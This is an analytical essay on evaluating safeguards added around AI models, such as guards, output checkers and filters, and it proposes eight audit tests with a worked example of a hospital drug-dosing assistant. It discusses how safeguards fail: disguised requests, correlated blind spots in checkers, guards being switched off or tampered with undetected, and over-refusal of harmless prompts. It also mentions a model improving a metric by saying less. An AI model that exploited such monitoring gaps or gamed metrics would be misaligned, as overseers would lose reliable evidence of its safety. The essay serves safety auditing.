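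Compliance rates alone can make two models look equally safe even if one would expose more dangerous knowledge when its safeguards failed. One evaluation of four models had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used a chemistry exam to estimate what each model knew, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. Both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% of the requests. But o1 scored 70–75% on the exam and Gemini 45%, so a failure of o1's safeguards would expose more dangerous knowledge.

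For the same reason, the hospital should publish the bare model's rate of 1 wrong dose in 100 beside WardAssist's 1 in 2,000, so readers can see how much WardAssist relies on the added parts to avoid wrong doses.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks and how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends that they evaluate safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because protection may differ between platforms. Developers should reassess safeguards as new findings emerge and tighten them as models become more capable. GovAI adds that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards around the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

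### Why a better score may not mean a safer system

One reason for caution is in the title of a May 2026 paper by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Neumann and Singh explain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* how the parts of a system can go wrong together. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The result is a formal report to the employer about a moment of stress, although each component might have passed its own test.

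Scores are often weak evidence even for the component they describe. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can rise while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

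### Eight tests

No regulator or standards body has adopted the tests in the table. They are suggestions based on the proposals above, the rules for crediting safeguards in chemical plants, and the weaknesses researchers have found in patches. An auditor could reasonably weigh the tests differently.

| Test | What the developer should show | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over trivial baselines | The patch beats a simple control, such as greedy decoding, a one-line instruction or blocking answers at random | No credit |
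| Gain under distribution shift | The gain holds on questions unlike those used for tuning | Credit only for questions like those tested |
| Side effects | How many right answers the patch blocks or spoils | No credit until the developer measures this |
| Independent errors | How many of this model's own errors a checker misses | No credit for the checker |
| Presence | The patch runs in every configuration the claim covers | Credit only where it runs |
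| Control | Who can change or disable the patch, and who would notice | Credit only for periods with records that it was on |
| Retesting | New results after each update to the model or the patch | Credit ends with the update |
| Reason for not training | Why no training fix was feasible or better | Credit for a limited time |

The last test is whether there was a good reason to patch the model instead of retraining it. It differs from the others because the reason doesn't affect how well the patch works. The test follows other industries in ranking design fixes above added safeguards, so a vendor that can retrain the model would need a better reason than a hospital that only rents it.

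### Did the patch do the work?

When a system has a guard in front of the model, either the guard can block a request or the model can decline it. Published refusal rates usually add the two together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted them separately by using the fixed message that a guard's block always produces. The same guard accounted for none, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals, depending on what it could read. The 99% came from a test in which the evaluators showed the guard plain versions of requests that an attacker would have disguised, so no deployed guard could match it.

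In another comparison, two systems built on the same model each received 100 harmful requests. The first refused all 100, and its guard produced 99 of those refusals. The second refused 91, none of them because of its guard. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a system whose guard does nothing may still be safe, because the model declines the requests itself. But then the guard deserves no credit, and the safety claim would fail if the vendor swapped in a more compliant model.

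A guard that blocks 99 requests may have prevented little harm, since the model might have declined most of them anyway. An auditor can find out only by running the model without the guard.

A patch can also score well by blocking too much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four models on disguised prompts. Their scores on harmful requests were within 0.08 of one another, so testing only those requests would barely have distinguished the models. Their scores on harmless requests spanned two-thirds of the possible range.

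False alarm rates are hard to predict from one set of prompts to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions, and found that this rate did not carry over to other harmless collections. When they ran seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate rates.

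### Does the checker share the model's blind spots?

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its own answer is right. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verification Mirage* with six open models that answer questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

Some of that could be leniency, so each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without being told which model wrote them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that are hard for any model to spot, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At the lower figure, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70% of its own. Hiding the first answer and asking again didn't help much, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

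A different model is better at checking an answer than the model that gave it. *PROVE* (2026), which also used medical images, measured how often a checking method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Self-checking scored 0.726, and checking by a different model scored 0.821.

Buying the checker from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, but also when both are accurate. Two accurate models from rival companies may therefore miss the same things.

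Adding more checkers brings less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for *n* judges with average correlation ρ gives the equivalent number of independent ones as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

or 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), which is about 3.5, the figure they report.

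A checker's miss rate also depends on the model it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had checkers judge language models' solutions to maths problems without seeing the answer key. One inexpensive checker missed 12% of the errors made by a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those made by a model with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues think stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch.

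On a harder set of problems, a stronger checker missed about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors. But it flagged 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

An auditor therefore can't carry a miss rate over from one model to another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers must test a checker on errors the model actually makes, because the checker may do very well on invented errors or another model's. Planting wrong doses is a sensible way to test the hospital's pharmacists, but it would be a poor test of the dose checker unless model M had produced the doses.

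### Is it running, and who can stop it?

Good answers don't prove that a patch is running. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested whether judges that read a system's output can detect tampering with one of its components, and concluded that a better judge doesn't solve the problem. It proposes listing the components that should be running in a manifest and having software compare that list with what it measures. The manifest can't cover undeclared components or protect against someone who can forge it.

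The hospital could add its own simple proof test, a script that sends each app a question every morning whose answer the dose checker should always block. The old ward app would fail on the first day. Passing shows only that the checker was on at that moment, so the hospital would still need a record of every change.

The auditor would also need to know who can change the patch. Neumann and Singh note that each party in an AI supply chain generally sees and controls only the components it manages. The vendor might switch off a filter to speed up responses, or a ward manager might raise a threshold after complaints about false alarms, without telling the person who signed the safety claim.

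### Six errors in a hundred

Suppose the hospital wants WardAssist to answer questions about drug interactions, and model M gets 6 in 100 of these questions wrong. The hospital adds a checker that withholds doubtful answers, which the pharmacist then has to look up. In both versions below, the checker also withholds 5% of right answers.

| Per 100 questions | No checker | Checker misses a tenth of errors | Checker misses half of errors |
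|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers shown | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Right answers shown | 94 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Share of shown answers that are wrong | 6% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

A hospital could overstate how much a checker reduces model M's errors by testing the checker on another model's errors. It might find that the checker misses a tenth of those errors and claim a tenfold reduction. But if the checker shares M's blind spots and misses half of M's errors, the real reduction is only twofold.

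Withholding answers at random is a useful baseline. The better checker withholds about 10 answers in 100 and leaves 0.6 errors, while withholding 10 at random would remove about 0.6 errors and leave 5.4. With the checker, however, pharmacists also have to look up 4.7 answers that were right, nearly half of those it withholds.

A second checker that also misses a tenth of errors seems to promise another tenfold reduction, to 0.06 wrong answers in 100. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same input. If they fail at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail at a rate of

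*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each checker misses a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. With 6 wrong answers in every 100, the two checkers together would let through 6 × 0.055 = 0.33. The second checker would therefore catch slightly less than half of the wrong answers the first one missed, but it would also add false alarms.

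Upgrading to a more accurate model could undo some of the benefit and even make the assistant less accurate. A new version might make only 3 errors in 100, but if those errors were subtler and the checker missed more than 20% of them, pharmacists would see more wrong answers than before.

### Rewriting the claim

The hospital's press office drafts the sentence "WardAssist's AI checker eliminates 90% of drug interaction errors." Suppose the evidence is a clinician review of 1,000 interaction questions drawn at random from real use. The model got 60 wrong. The checker stopped all but 6 of those wrong answers, but it also withheld 47 right ones.

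Six wrong answers in 1,000 is a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 1.2%, the chance of seeing six or fewer wrong answers would be just under 5%, so the hospital can claim a rate of at most 1.2% with 95% confidence. Compared with the bare model's 6%, that supports crediting the checker with a fivefold reduction instead of tenfold. A larger sample with the same error rate would support more credit.

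The old ward app still bypasses the checker, and the 1,000 reviewed questions all went through the new app, so the claim has to exclude the old one or the hospital has to shut it down. A supportable version would be:

"WardAssist 2.2, which consists of model M, the handbook search and the interaction checker, shows a wrong answer to at most 1.2 in 100 questions that our pharmacists ask in English about drug interactions in adults. It withholds about 10 answers in 100, nearly half of which are right. This claim does not cover the old ward app and stops applying if anyone changes the model, the search or the checker."

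This is less attractive as advertising, but a pharmacist can act on it. It also makes clearer that 1.2 in 100 may be too many, which the draft's percentage hid. Credit measures how much a patch helps, and the hospital still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Objections to strict credit

One objection is that only outcomes matter. A patient given the wrong dose gains nothing from knowing whether the fault lay in the weights or a checker. If the hospital has measured a low error rate in real use, questions about how it was achieved seem like needless paperwork. One could even argue that the training fix should bear the burden of proof. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), on a tool that finds security flaws in software, holds that developers should change a model's weights only if this beats low-effort prompt changes on identical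 test items.

An error rate measured in real use is the best evidence an auditor can have, and a good random sample settles several of the eight tests at once. But a safety claim also applies to future use, and an audit of past answers can't show whether someone will switch the checker off or whether it will work with the next model.

Outcomes are also easy to mismeasure. Rajput and colleagues ran a system whose own checker kept estimating an error rate near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. According to the security paper, a model can also improve on a popular metric by saying less. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, which counts a trivial error the same as a fatal one.

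The objection sometimes succeeds against the last test. If strong evidence shows that the remaining risk is tiny, asking why the developer didn't retrain the model achieves little, unless a law such as the AI Act requires an answer.

Defenders of patches can also argue that training fixes are harder to inspect. An auditor can switch a checker off, compare results, and read a log of everything it blocked. A training fix is spread across billions of weights and has no off switch or log, and its side effects could appear anywhere. When Rajput and colleagues trained two small models on corrected versions of answers that the checker had rejected, both models got worse and eventually broke down, and the system's own metrics didn't show the decline. Strict rules for patches might push developers towards training fixes, which are less transparent.

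An auditor shouldn't credit training fixes automatically either, since most of the tests for patches also apply to them. A developer can compare the retrained model with the previous version, test it on unfamiliar questions, look for side effects and repeat these checks after the next update. Training has an advantage only on presence and control, because the fix is part of the new weights wherever they are used and a ward manager can't turn it off. The failed retraining used one crude method on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't count against training fixes in general.

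A more practical worry is that **strict rules discourage quick repairs**. If someone discovers that WardAssist confuses two drugs with similar names, a filter could block both names within a day. A developer who knew that the filter would earn no credit until it had passed weeks of tests might work on something else instead, leaving patients at risk in the meantime.

However, whether the hospital may install the filter is a separate question from whether an auditor should credit it. The hospital should install the filter at once, provided the filter can be removed just as quickly, and leave the published error rate unchanged until it has results. It has a strong reason to act, because leaving a known fault uncorrected would make its existing claim false.

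An auditor can also credit the ability to respond quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours, and evaluators assess this rapid patching as a safeguard in its own right. If a hospital could show that it had dealt with its last ten reported faults within two days, without causing new ones, it would deserve some credit for that record even before anyone tested its next repair.

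The hardest objection to answer is that auditors lack access. The tests require results without the patch, records of who changed what, and a list of every configuration. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. If auditors can't apply the scheme, it might only produce paperwork that gives false confidence, or favour large companies that can afford to prepare that paperwork.

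Some of the tests need less access than they seem to. Any customer could send a product harmless questions and count the refusals, or try it on unfamiliar cases, and so can an auditor. Zhang and colleagues used only stored answers to separate the guard's blocks from the model's refusals, but they knew the guard's exact block message because they ran the system themselves. A developer could give an auditor that message without revealing anything about the model.

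An auditor can't establish presence or control from output alone. Charnock and colleagues propose a common set of terms for levels of access, which an auditor could use to state what access each finding relied on. If the developer refuses the necessary access, the auditor should withhold that part of the credit. The developer can still keep its secrets and make a smaller claim.
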